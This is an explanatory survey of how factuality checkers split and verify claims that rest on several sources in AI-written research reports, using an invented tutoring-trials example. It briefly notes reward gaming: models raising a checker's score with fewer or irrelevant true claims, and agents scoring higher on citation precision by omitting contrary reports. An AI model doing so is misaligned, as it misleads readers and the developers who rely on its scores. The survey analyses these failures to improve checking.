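# Splitting and checking claims that rest on several sources: counts, comparisons, computed numbers and causal summaries

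## How claims are split and checked, and which claims need several sources

A factuality checker is a program that estimates how much of a text is supported by trusted sources. Most current checkers split the text into small statements, look for evidence on each one separately, and compute the share that the evidence supports. This works when one page is enough to check each statement, as it usually is for a date of birth. Research reports, which AI systems now write on request, also contain claims that no single page is enough to check, such as "most studies find", "A ranks above B" or "the gap has grown". Researchers disagree about how to split and check these claims. This matters in practice because developers also use checkers' scores to train the models that write the reports.

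### What a deep research agent produces

A deep research agent is an AI system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, describe a minimal version that can search the web, fetch a page or stop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and snippets, and a fetch returns the content of one page. The agent alternates between searching and fetching to collect documents, then writes its report from the question and those documents. A deep search agent uses the same three actions to find one specific answer. Yu and colleagues think the harder job for the research agent is reconciling the sources and organising their contents.

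The commercial products look much the same to the user. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user describes the outcome they want, can change the research plan ChatGPT proposes, and gets a structured report with citations or links.

Larger systems divide the work. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models trained for legal and other professional research, describes an agent with a planner, several researchers and a reporter. The planner breaks the question into topics, typically three to five. Each researcher works on one topic without seeing what the others find. The reporter, which has no search tools, then writes the text from the merged findings and is instructed to attach a citation to every claim. A claim that begins "most trials find" is often first written at this stage, when the reporter combines many findings, so there may be no document that contains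 it.

A careful reader still has to check the result, and Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that the main burden is tracing which passage supports which sentence. They cite an earlier audit, DeepTRACE, which found citation accuracy of 40 to 80 per cent depending on the system. Tracing by hand at those error rates is slow, which is the reason to automate it.

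### From a text to a score

The usual method has the name "decompose-then-verify", and Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, call it the dominant framework for checking long texts. A line from a biography of Marie Curie shows how it runs: "She was born in Warsaw in 1868 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911." (The year of birth is wrong; it should be 1867.)

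The checker begins with claim splitting, also called decomposition, in which a language model breaks the text into smaller statements to check one at a time. Many systems aim for atomic claims, which each state a single fact and should be too small to split further. The text here contains three: she was born in Warsaw, she was born in 1868, and she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911.

A claim that begins with "she" is little use as a search query, so the model also rewrites each claim until a reader could understand it without the surrounding text, for example by replacing "she" with "Marie Curie". This step is called decontextualization, and some systems do it before splitting. Magomere and colleagues give their model two sentences on either side of the one being rewritten, which is enough to resolve a pronoun but may not be enough to resolve a phrase like "the trials discussed above".

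A retrieval program then searches for evidence on each claim in Wikipedia, on the web or in the documents that the text cites, and returns a few passages. Magomere and colleagues take the top five passages from Wikipedia or the top ten results from Google. One of the four checkers that *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares takes the top five results from Google.

A verifier, which is a model or program that decides whether evidence supports a claim, then checks whether the passages entail the claim. Evidence entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the evidence is true. A page that gives Curie's birthplace as Warsaw entails the first claim, and one that gives her year of birth as 1867 contradicts the second.

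The last step turns the verdicts into a number. The basic formula is a precision:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{number of supported claims}}{\text{number of all claims}}$$

The Curie sentence scores 2/3. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) brought the formula into wide use in *FACTSCORE* and stated its three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact, every fact counts equally, and the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. They chose to check biographies against Wikipedia because that pairing meets these conditions fairly well. Research reports meet them badly, especially the last, because people commission such reports largely to find out what can be concluded from sources that conflict and overlap. The formula also doesn't penalize omissions, so a model can improve its score by writing fewer facts.

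The score also depends on the splitter, which determines the number of claims in the denominator. If the splitter had kept "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1868" in one piece, the same sentence would have scored 1/2. Huang (2025) notes more generally in *DecMetrics* that two splitters will give a text different scores if they cut it into different numbers of claims. In tests by Magomere and colleagues, the average number of claims ranged from under 2 with one splitter to almost 23 with another.

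Some checkers grade claims instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. In *Thomson*, a claim scores 1 if the cited evidence entails it, 0.5 if the evidence partly supports it, 0.1 if it has no supporting citation, 0.05 if the evidence is irrelevant and 0 if the evidence contradicts it. The overall score is the mean across all claims.

Developers can use such a score as a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to raise. They have the model write several answers to the same question, run the checker on each, and adjust the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Thomson* uses its mean this way. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward based on the plain fraction of supported claims, with extra terms for detail and relevance so that the model cannot earn a high reward with a very short answer.

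### Five kinds of claim that need several sources

A multi-source claim is one that no single source supports, though several together may. Its source set is the documents or studies that a checker has to consider to judge it. The same sentence can be a single-source or a multi-source claim, depending on how the agent arrived at it. "Most trials find no effect" is a single-source claim if the agent cites a published review that contains that sentence, but a multi-source claim if the agent read the trials and did the counting itself.

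Five kinds come up again and again in research reports:

- An aggregative claim is about how many, or what share, of the sources or cases show something. "Most of the restaurant's reviews are positive."
- A comparative claim puts one thing above another or ranks several. "Of the chain's branches, the one on Station Road gets the best ratings for service."
- A trend claim is about change over time. "The company's profit margin has widened since 2021", written from annual accounts that each give one year's margin.
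- A computed number is a figure that the report's author calculated from figures in the sources. "The four surveys put support at 46 per cent on average."
- A causal summary attributes an effect to a cause on the strength of several studies. "Smaller classes improve reading", written from one study that links class size to teachers' time and another that links teachers' time to reading.

These claims have to be checked in different ways. In *Evergreen*, Lee, Yeom and colleagues (2026) studied the claims in AI-written summaries of large tables of text at Snowflake, a data company, and found many that involved majorities, groups and rankings. One review that mentions vegan food can refute "no reviewers mention vegan options", but no single review can refute "the majority of reviews are positive", so the checker has to tally the reviews. Lee and colleagues also distinguish such claims from questions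 where one document leads to the next, as when one page names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace. The checker can stop once it has both of those facts, but for a majority it has to keep reading until the remaining reviews could no longer change the outcome.

Causal claims need a different check. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) labels each claim in an AI-written investment memo with its type and the operation needed to check it. For wording like "driven by" or "due to", the operation is to check whether the sources explicitly support the causal explanation. Other checkers use broader categories. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which runs the pipeline on financial research reports, divides claims into numeric and descriptive, so an average the agent calculated is in the same category as a share price it copied.

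*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model can check a claim from a single passage instead of the wider literature. It used 406 claims about molecular interactions, with the verdicts of expert-curated databases as the answer key. Given one reference abstract chosen by experts, the model agreed with the databases on 60.3 per cent of the claims. Given five abstracts from a simple search, it agreed on 52.2 per cent. In both conditions it labelled too many claims refuted, because it treated the absence of explicit support as evidence against them. The paper's own system, which searches repeatedly and keeps a running record of findings, reached about 80 per cent agreement on one of the two databases and 78 per cent on the other. The experiment shows that even a plain-looking scientific statement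 can need more than one paper behind it, and that a few more passages may make the verdict worse. The claims were short statements such as "CSK directly activates SRC", with no counts or averages, so the experiment does not measure how checkers handle the five kinds above.

### The tutoring example

An invented example lets us compare methods on one sentence. Suppose several trials have compared two tutoring programmes, A and B, and seven trial reports, R1 to R7, each give the difference in average test score between the two groups of pupils. A positive number means A's pupils did better.

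| Trial report | Year | Score difference, A minus B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2016 | +2 |
| R2 | 2017 | −1 |
| R3 | 2018 | −3 |
| R4 | 2020 | +3 |
| R5 | 2021 | −3 |
| R6 | 2022 | +8 |
| R7 | 2023 | +8 (same trial as R6) |

A deep research agent reads all seven and writes, "Most trials find that A outperforms B, by 2 points on average, and the gap has grown." This sentence contains four of the five kinds of multi-source claim: an aggregative claim, a comparison, a computed number and a trend. The fifth kind, a causal summary, would add a reason, such as "because A's tutors have better training", but the table has no evidence on that.

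"Most trials find that A outperforms B" is a claim about a majority of trials. A is ahead by 3 points in R4, and B is ahead by 1 in R2. Each report covers only its own trial, so neither alone can establish or refute the claim.

The average in "by 2 points on average" comes from adding all seven differences, which gives 14, and dividing by 7. No trial report contains that calculation. R1 has the figure +2, which makes the claim look easier to check, but that figure is the result of a single trial in 2016. A verifier that accepts it as support has only matched the number.

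"The gap has grown" needs differences from at least two dates. Each report has one.

Taken together, the seven reports roughly support what the agent wrote. Four of the seven differences are positive, the mean is 2, and the last difference is larger than the first (though R6 and R7 describe the same trial, so counting reports is different from counting trials). A checker that judges each claim against one report at a time will miss this combined support. Passing several reports to the verifier at once doesn't solve this if the retrieval step stops at five. A is ahead in two of the five if the search returns R1 to R5, and in four of the five if it returns R1, R2, R4, R6 and R7, so the verdict on "most" depends on the search ranking.

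### Five positions and three questions

There are five main positions on how a checker should handle the agent's sentence. The first is to split it into single facts like any other sentence, as Min and colleagues do with biographies, and look for a source for each. The second is to keep the sentence whole and check it against all its sources together, which fits the checking instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) that allow that "joint evidence may support a claim". The third is to separate what each source reports from the inference that joins the reports. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), any trustworthy literature synthesis should make this distinction. The fourth, used by Lee and colleagues, is to translate the sentence into an operation that a program can run, either a count or a ranking. A related method splits computed numbers and trends into inputs, formula and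 scope. The fifth is to grade how far the wording exceeds the evidence, which Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) do on a five-point scale in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*.

Three questions divide these positions:

- Do splitters built on biographies work on research reports, where the meaning of a claim may depend on a passage several pages away? (*DeepFact* (2026) has its checker read the whole report first.)
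- Which studies does a word like "most" cover, and which of them count as separate, given that two reports of one trial are not independent evidence, a rule that *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) writes into its instructions to the verifier?
- What does each rule teach a model that is trained on it, when, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found of one such reward, a model can raise its score with claims that are true and beside the point?

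## Split every sentence into single facts

On this view, the checker can handle a research report exactly as it would a biography of Marie Curie.

### The case for small facts

Min and colleagues developed FACTSCORE because a sentence is too large a unit to check. In the biographies they collected from ChatGPT in 2023, a sentence contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 per cent of sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. If a checker requires the whole sentence to be right, every mixed sentence scores zero, and a biography with one wrong date per sentence gets the same score as one that is entirely invented.

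Checking single facts also shows which part of a sentence is wrong. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to correct sentences from biographies it had written, using passages from Wikipedia. When they added a list of the facts in each sentence, which people had marked true or false, its score for finding the wrong words rose from 43.9 to 63.5 out of 100, and its score for the corrections rose from 16.8 to 28.3. Verdicts from an automatic checker would presumably help less, because some would be wrong.

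Single facts are also easier to judge. For a whole sentence, annotators need a label such as "partly supported", and they disagree about what counts as partly. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, gives the same reason for keeping facts short. A yes or no is usually enough for a single fact. When two annotators worked on the same biographies for Min and colleagues, they agreed on 88 to 96 per cent of the facts, depending on which model had written the text. Single facts are easier to search for as well. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence in which a prime minister announces a stimulus package and unemployment falls to 3.8 per cent. There may be no article that mentions both, but a search for either half will probably find something.

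Finally, a percentage makes texts of different lengths comparable. GPT-4's biographies contained 61 facts on average and ChatGPT's 37, yet Min and colleagues could rank both, along with ten other models and a set of human-written biographies. They scored 6,500 texts automatically, which would have cost about $26,000 by hand. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extended the comparison to 16 models and six kinds of writing, and *Only Say What You Know* uses its score as the main measure of factuality.

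### One sentence from a biography

Min and colleagues teach the splitter with worked examples in their prompt. One is about a successful producer and engineer who has worked with "a wide variety of artists, including Willie Nelson, Tim McGraw, and Taylor Swift". It yields ten facts. Four are that he is successful, that he is a producer, that he is an engineer, and that he has worked with a wide variety of artists. The other six are two for each musician, that the musician is an artist and that the man has worked with them.

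The checker now searches for evidence on each fact. Suppose it finds support for everything except the work with Taylor Swift. The sentence scores 9/10, and an editor knows which name to remove. (The sentence also earns a point for the fact that Taylor Swift is an artist, which nobody doubted.)

One document is enough to settle nearly every fact on this list. Min and colleagues relied on that when they asked annotators to support each fact with a single Wikipedia sentence. They foresaw an exception in a person's age at death, a computed number that may require one sentence with the date of birth and another with the date of death. Their instructions let the annotator choose a section that contains both dates, or settle for one of the two sentences. "A wide variety of artists" poses a similar problem because it takes several collaborations to establish, and the worked example leaves it whole.

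### What later splitters changed

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, asked whether the small claims match the sentence they came from. In their example, a sentence calls Charles Babbage a French mathematician, philosopher and food critic. If the splitter returns only "Charles Babbage was a mathematician", the errors go unchecked. Their measure, DECOMPSCORE, is the average number of claims per text that the original sentence supports. A splitter that drops parts of a sentence, or leaves them joined, gets a lower score. Their splitter scored 42.3 on generated biographies, while FACTSCORE's scored about 32. They recommend deleting any claim that the original sentence does not support, so that a model doesn't lose marks for something the splitter invented.

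Song and colleagues complained instead that splitters extract things nobody would want to check. SAFE, a successor to FACTSCORE, produced "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". VERISCORE extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with the details of time, place or relation that identify it. Three annotators compared its output with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, uses the same definition. Claims that fit this definition are longer, averaging 12 words in answers to everyday questions, compared with 7 in FACTSCORE's biographies.

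Song and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves some claims hard to check. One example is the claim that a championship victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. A checker can confirm both the victory and the reputation without establishing that the victory solidified the reputation. Another example, that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge, may need a large body of documents to establish. Their checker tends to label such claims unsupported, and a reader can't tell from the label whether the model made them up.

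Splitting a sentence removes context, and decontextualization sometimes puts too much back. In an example from *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), the claim that he gained recognition in the mid-1990s becomes a claim that Liam Neeson, "the actor from Northern Ireland", did so. The new claim contains two facts, and it is unclear which one the verifier should check. Their remedy is to show the verifier the short claim beside a longer version and ask for a verdict on the short claim only. On one fixed set of biographies, the average score was 33 per cent with splitting alone and 61.5 per cent when they added context first, then split, then used the paired check. The scores of two texts are therefore comparable only if the same splitter and verifier produced both.

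*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) adds two steps before splitting. Selection removes unverifiable content. Disambiguation then discards a sentence if readers with the context would probably still disagree about its meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson tested their extractor, Claimify, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. The source text entailed 99 per cent of the extracted claims. In 91.8 per cent of cases, Claimify correctly identified whether a sentence contained anything to check.

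Metropolitansky and Larson do not grade splitters on how small their claims are, because splitting "lacks a clear endpoint". A sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York obviously contains two claims, but one could also extract "California exists". They acknowledge that their extractor may let through "The unemployment rate decreased in California", which gives no period, because no phrase in it has two readings. "The gap has grown" in the tutoring sentence also gives no period.

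### The tutoring sentence

A cautious splitter cuts "Most trials find that A outperforms B, by 2 points on average, and the gap has grown" at its joins. That gives three claims:

| Claim | Reports that support it alone |
|---|---|
| Most trials find that A outperforms B. | none |
| A outperforms B by 2 points on average. | none |
| The gap between A and B has grown. | none |

A strict verifier that checks one report at a time gives this 0/3. Splitting the sentence is still useful, because if the agent had miscalculated the average, a reader would want to know that the error was in the average and not in the count.

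Other splitters go further. If the agent had written "Most trials, including R1, R4, R6 and R7, find that A outperforms B", a splitter could turn this into four claims, one for each named report. Each report would support its own claim, so the score would be 4/4, but the word "most" would go unchecked. Replacing "most" with "a few" would produce the same four claims, and the score would still be 4/4 if twenty other reports found that B outperforms A.

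Claimify's prompt contains a worked example of this loss. The original sentence says that many notable sustainability leaders like Jane do not work directly for a corporation. An intermediate rewrite keeps the point that this is true of many leaders, but the final list says only that Jane is a sustainability leader and that Jane does not work directly for a corporation. Elsewhere, the prompt keeps the "mostly" in a sentence about trade relations that have "mostly suffered", so it gives the model examples of both keeping and dropping qualifiers.

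FACTSCORE's example with the artists suggests that the splitter would keep the general claim and list the individual ones beside it. The tutoring sentence would then score a respectable 4/5, even though the claim that failed is its main one.

### Why "most" does not split

The sentence about the producer splits well because it is close to a conjunction, a series of statements joined by "and". A conjunction is true exactly when all its parts are true, so the verdicts on the parts determine the verdict on the whole. Wanner and colleagues, who introduced DECOMPSCORE, build their splitter on this idea. They draw on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and on a later semantic theory that analyses a sentence as a conjunction of simple statements, each about a property of one thing or a relation between two. They tested the splitter only on biographies.

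"Most" has another structure. Let $p_1$ stand for "R1 finds A ahead", $p_2$ for "R2 finds A ahead", and so on up to $p_7$. Most of seven means at least four, and there are 35 ways to choose four reports out of seven. The claim is therefore a disjunction, a series joined by "or", of 35 conjunctions:

$$(p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge p_3 \wedge p_4) \vee (p_1 \wedge p_2 \wedge p_3 \wedge p_5) \vee \dots \vee (p_4 \wedge p_5 \wedge p_6 \wedge p_7)$$

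In the tutoring table, exactly one of the 35 combinations is true, the one with R1, R4, R6 and R7. The agent's original sentence doesn't assert that combination or any other. Someone who knows only that most of the seven reports favour A cannot infer that R1 does. The individual results are evidence for the claim, not parts of it, so a splitter that followed the advice to delete whatever the sentence does not support would have to delete them.

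A logician could still write the claim as a conjunction, because at least four of the seven reports favour A exactly when every group of four includes at least one that does. That makes 35 claims, each of which a single report can confirm. But counting the reports that favour A is easier, because the splitter would have to know the full list of reports in advance, and a claim about a majority of 20 reports would split into 184,756 claims.

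One more document can also overturn a majority. If an eighth report has B ahead, all the earlier verdicts on individual reports remain correct, but A now leads in four of eight, which is only half. Curie's birthplace is different because a page that gives it as Warsaw still entails that she was born there, whatever other pages say. To support "most", the evidence must include the fact that there are no other reports, and none of the seven contains that.

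In *Generalized Quantifiers and Natural Language* (1981), Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proved the more general result that first-order logic cannot define "most" in the sense of "more than half". First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some", where "all" and "some" range over individual things. In the example, no first-order formula that uses only the predicates "is a trial" and "finds A ahead" is true exactly when more than half of the trials find A ahead, even if we consider only finite sets of trials.

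A formula with ten quantifiers, for example, can refer to at most ten trials at once. It therefore has the same truth value whether ten trials support A and ten go against it, or eleven support A and ten go against it. But "most trials support A" is false in the first case and true in the second.

The theorem rules out a general recipe, one that works for sets of every size, for rewriting "most" as a fixed combination of "all" and "some" statements about individual trials. It doesn't prevent us from checking the agent's sentence, because the formula with 35 parts for the seven named reports can be written in first-order logic. A logic that also includes numbers or sets can define "most" in general.

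### Can better instructions keep "most" intact?

Defenders of splitting can reply that the method doesn't require breaking up claims like "most trials find". A prompt can tell the model to leave counts and comparisons whole and to split only separate claims joined by "and".

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) do something close to this in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, where they split the reports and intermediate notes of six deep research agents into small claims. They instruct the model not to split a sentence in a way that would damage its meaning, and to preserve "all modifiers, conditions, and qualifiers" that belong to the main clause. They then use a second prompt to have a model review the claims under the same rule. Neither prompt mentions quantifiers or comparisons, and the worked examples cover things like job locations. But "most" is ordinarily read as a modifier, so a capable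 model should keep it.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of prompt revision works. Two annotators went through 20 research runs, about 8,800 small units, and found discrepancies in 71 per cent of the units they reviewed. After three rounds of checking and revision, the figure was about 4 per cent, and the remaining discrepancies were minor. But the audit also covered how the system parsed web pages and judged the agents' plans, so its figures don't measure how often the system kept a quantifier.

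Automatic repair might also help. After the splitter, Tran and colleagues run a program that restores any names, dates, numbers, percentages and sums of money missing from the claims. It should catch a missing "2 points" but would miss the loss of "most", which belongs to none of those classes, though adding a list of quantifiers doesn't look hard. Metropolitansky and Larson can already measure such losses, at least in principle, by listing the separate pieces of information in a sentence and checking whether the claims cover each one. By that test, "numerous stars and stripes" fails to cover a flag with 50 stars and 13 stripes.

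The reply works for splitting, but it doesn't change the verifier. In Zhan and colleagues' system, a claim passes if at least one document supports it. Even if the splitter works perfectly and keeps "most trials find that A outperforms B" whole, the claim should still fail, because the verifier would need to check all seven reports together to confirm it.

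## Keep the sentence whole and check it against all its sources together

The obvious repair is to leave the agent's sentence as it stands, join the texts of all seven source reports, and have the verifier check whether together they entail the sentence.

### The case for one joint verdict

Someone who writes "most trials find that A outperforms B" and cites seven reports is claiming that the seven establish this together. Checking the sentence against each report separately tests a claim that the writer never made. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, check citations in this way. They pair each sentence with each page it cites, and a pair scores 0 if the facts are contradicted, absent or uncertain on that page. A strict judge would give the "most" claim seven zeros, although the count is correct. (A lenient one might pass the four favourable reports, because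 the instructions also accept facts that are "consistent" with the page.)

Pairwise checking may also distort comparisons between agents. When Onweller and colleagues raised the number of tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of pairs that passed fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the fall to information overload, which may be right, but an agent that reads more sources presumably also writes more sentences that combine them, and pairwise checking gives such sentences lower scores even when they are correct. A joint check of the same texts would show how much of the fall remains.

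The other argument for keeping the sentence whole is that nothing gets lost in splitting, so "most" stays in the sentence, as does the lead that "the gap" refers to. *DeepFact* labels whole sentences for this reason. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) has some evidence on when splitting is worth the risk. On PHEMEPlus, a dataset of rumours, splitting raised macro-F1 (an accuracy score that weights every verdict label equally) by 0.06 when each sub-claim came with its own evidence. When the verifier got the evidence for the whole claim each time, the gain disappeared, and on another dataset, MMM-Fact, splitting lowered the score by 0.07. The tutoring sentence resembles the cases without a gain, because its count, average and trend all rest on the same seven reports.

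A checker can also split the sentence and still check each part against all the sources together. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) extracts small claims from a report and judges each against all the pages it cites. The verifier in *Dr.Credit* (2026) splits a claim into propositions before judging the sources' "joint coverage". Someone who favors splitting could therefore adopt the joint check and keep most of the splitting method.

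### The ALCE measures

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first standard form of the joint check in a benchmark called ALCE. A model answers a question from a large collection of 100-word passages and cites passages after each sentence. ALCE then scores the citations for recall and precision.

Let $s$ be a sentence and $C$ the set of passages it cites. Let $\phi(\text{evidence}, s)$ be the verdict of an entailment model, which is 1 if the evidence entails the sentence and 0 otherwise. Citation recall for the sentence is 1 if it has at least one citation and

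$$\phi(\text{all passages in } C \text{ joined together},\ s) = 1.$$

Otherwise it is 0. The recall of an answer is the average over its sentences.

Citation precision looks for padding. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it fails to support the sentence alone and the others support it without $c$:

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \phi(C \text{ without } c,\ s) = 1.$$

A citation scores 1 if the sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. Gao and colleagues allow some redundancy because people often cite extra sources for an important claim, such as medical advice. If two pages each give Curie's birthplace as Warsaw, either page alone supports the sentence that she was born there, so both citations score 1.

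They compared the verdicts with human judgements and found that recall was right 85.1 per cent of the time and precision 77.6 per cent. Human annotators confirmed the label "irrelevant" in only 66.1 per cent of cases. The entailment model gives only a yes or a no, so it can't mark a passage as supporting part of a sentence. In an example from *ALiiCE* (2024), one citation covers a whole sentence and another covers half of it. The second counts as redundant, although a reader would find it reasonable. *ALiiCE* therefore goes back to splitting the sentence, so that each citation can be matched to its own part.

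### What the precision rule does to "most"

Suppose the agent writes "Most trials find that A outperforms B" and cites all seven reports. Suppose the verifier counts only the reports it receives, treats each one as a trial, and does not accept a single report as evidence about "most trials".

A is ahead in four of the seven reports, so recall is 1. No report supports the sentence alone, so precision depends on whether the others still support it when the checker removes one. Removing R2, which favours B, leaves A ahead in four of six. That is still most, so R2 is irrelevant, as are R3 and R5. Removing R1, which favours A, leaves A ahead in three of six, which is only half, so R1 is needed, as are R4, R6 and R7. Precision is therefore 4/7, and the agent loses marks for citing the three reports that went against its claim.

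It could do better by citing less:

| Reports cited | A is ahead in | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 4 of 7 | 1 | 4/7 |
| All except R2 | 4 of 6 | 1 | 0/6 |
| R1, R4, R6 and R7 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 0/4 |
| R6 and R7 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 2/2 |

The zeros arise because removing any one report still leaves a majority, so the rule marks every citation as irrelevant. The agent with the perfect score cites only R6 and R7, which describe the same trial.

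These figures depend on how the verifier treats a single report. If it accepts a claim on one favourable report, the four precision scores become 4/7, 4/6, 4/4 and 2/2, and the agent gains each time it drops a contrary report. Under either assumption, a contrary report never counts as relevant, because removing it can only enlarge the majority. Recall doesn't correct for this, since it is 1 in every row. *DeepFact* makes the general point that checking claims against their cited sources misses cherry-picking.

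Gao and colleagues did not design the rule for such claims. They allowed at most three citations per sentence and used questions such as "When did the US break away from England?" They also describe an alternative that Nelson Liu and colleagues had used with human judges. Under it, a citation passes if it fully supports the sentence, or if it partly supports a sentence that the citations establish only when taken together. The favourable reports would then pass in every row, since each is plausibly part of the support for "most". R2, R3 and R5 would still fail unless the judge accepted contrary results as part of a count. A rule suited to counts would treat a report as relevant if it belongs to the set being counted, whichever programme it favours.

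### How evaluators word the check in 2026

Citation recall has remained in use since the 2023 benchmark. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, call it the standard measure of factuality for deep research reports. They measured it at 58.7 per cent for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit, three open-source systems near the top of a public leaderboard.

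The verifier is now usually a general language model with written instructions, so evaluators can specify what counts as joint support. *CompareDR*, a benchmark that compares reports from nine systems, has one of the more careful sets of instructions. The checker may accept several sources as supporting a claim together, but is told "do not infer missing premises". It must preserve dates, scales, denominators and qualifications, label a source that supports only one component as "partial", and explain which source supports which part. It also gives separate verdicts on whether the cited pages support the claim and whether the claim is true on all the evidence found, so a page the checker finds later can't make a bad citation count as a good one.

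In one case from the benchmark, a report on removing alcohol from wine described a device called a spinning cone column and gave its operating temperatures, but cited a study of a different technology with different operating conditions. After the check, the report's evidence score fell from 4 to 3 out of 5.

For the tutoring sentence, the rule on missing premises helps catch selective citation. If the agent cites only the four favourable reports, the checker doesn't know how the other trials came out and should not assume that there were none. If the agent cites all seven, the checker has every result and only has to count. A stricter reader could object that a premise is still missing, namely that these seven are all the trials. The checker could meet this objection by following the instruction to preserve denominators, accepting "four of the seven reports" but withholding full support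 from "most trials".

It is unclear how much the careful wording improves verdicts. The *CompareDR* evaluator agreed with a human reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs of reports, and on the same number when its scoring ignored the check's findings. That is weak evidence against the check, because a preference between two long reports depends on many things besides citations. However, an audit of the verdicts did find errors. Some reports lost marks because the checker couldn't open their sources, even though it was instructed not to treat failed access as contradiction.

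### Large source sets and undiagnosed errors

A joint check requires all the evidence to fit in the verifier's input at once. In one example in *ALiiCE*, ALCE's three short passages were already too long for the entailment model. Current models accept far longer inputs, but source sets can be long too. Checking a claim about 200 trials, with reports of 8,000 words each, would require the verifier to process 1.6 million words.

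One solution is to shorten the sources first. Chen and colleagues have a small model summarize each page to about 20 per cent of its length, with instructions to keep anything that could support or contradict the claims. Even at that length, the 200 reports would come to 320,000 words. Summaries are also risky for counts, because one lost result can change the verdict. If the summary of R4 omits the score difference, the verifier will find A ahead in three of six.

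Hirsch and colleagues also reduce the reading, by checking each sentence only against the material given to the agent that wrote it, which may be a few pages of notes instead of hundreds of documents. A model extracts every passage that supports the sentence, even partially, and then tests whether the passages together entail it.

This works well for a sentence whose parts need different sources, but it can fail when the sentence makes a claim about a majority. Suppose R4 had favoured B, so that A led in only three of seven. The passages that support "most trials find that A outperforms B" would come from R1, R6 and R7, where A leads in all three. The model might detect the contrary reports while extracting these passages, but the final test would not include them. For "most", a joint check has to select both the passages that support the claim and those that contradict it.

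Even when everything fits, a single verdict doesn't show which part of a sentence is wrong, which is why Min and colleagues split sentences. *DeepFact*, for example, labels a sentence "inconclusive" or "contradictory" if any part of it deserves that label. A reader who sees a label such as "partial" knows that something is wrong, but needs an explanation like the one *CompareDR* asks for to find out what.

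The verdict also doesn't show how the error arose. The agent may have failed to find one of the reports, misread a minus sign in R2, miscounted, or left out a citation. Hirsch and colleagues recover part of this history. If the agent's inputs don't support the sentence, they label it a hallucination. If the inputs do support it, they look for a fault in the citations by checking whether the agent relied on uncited material, cited nothing itself, or cited too few of the sources it used. They also trace the sentence back through the agents to find the one that introduced the error. On 50 sentences, the automatic labels matched those of human annotators 76 per cent of the time.

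In AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of the errors in final reports began with the agent that assembles the report. About 31 per cent of the errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation faults. Combining sources seems particularly hard. Errors appeared in 0.9 per cent of the sampled sentences when MS-Agent summarised single documents, but in 62 per cent when AI-Q summarised everything a search had returned. The two systems use different models, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference.

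A developer can use these labels to find which agent to fix, but they don't distinguish a wrong reading from a wrong inference. Suppose one agent misreads R2 as favouring A, and another reads all seven reports correctly but counts five wins instead of four. Both would write "five of the seven trials favour A", and both sentences would get the label "hallucination".

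## Separate what each source reports from the inference that joins them

A checker can tell these two agents apart by checking their reading and their reasoning separately. The checker treats "most trials find that A outperforms B" as the conclusion of a short argument whose premises are findings, each reported by one source. It compares each finding with its source, then takes the findings as given and asks whether the conclusion follows from them.

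In the tutoring example, the findings are seven statements such as "R1 reports that A's pupils scored 2 points higher" and "R2 reports that B's pupils scored 1 point higher". An ordinary verifier can check each one against a single document. The inference is that A is ahead in four of the seven reports, and therefore in most of them. The agent that misread R2 fails on one finding but passes on the inference, because "five of the seven" follows from what it thought it had read. The agent that miscounted passes on all seven findings but fails on the inference.

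The words "R1 reports that" are part of the finding. When Metropolitansky and Larson test whether a sentence entails a claim taken from it, they treat "John highlights that transparent communication is a critical part of Project Alpha" as a statement about what John says, which does not entail that transparent communication is critical. Similarly, suppose trial report R1 says that A outperforms B, and R2 says that B outperforms A. A checker that drops the attributions will verify each claim against its source and end up with two claims that cannot both be true. If it keeps the attributions, both findings are true, and the inference that joins them has to account for the conflict.

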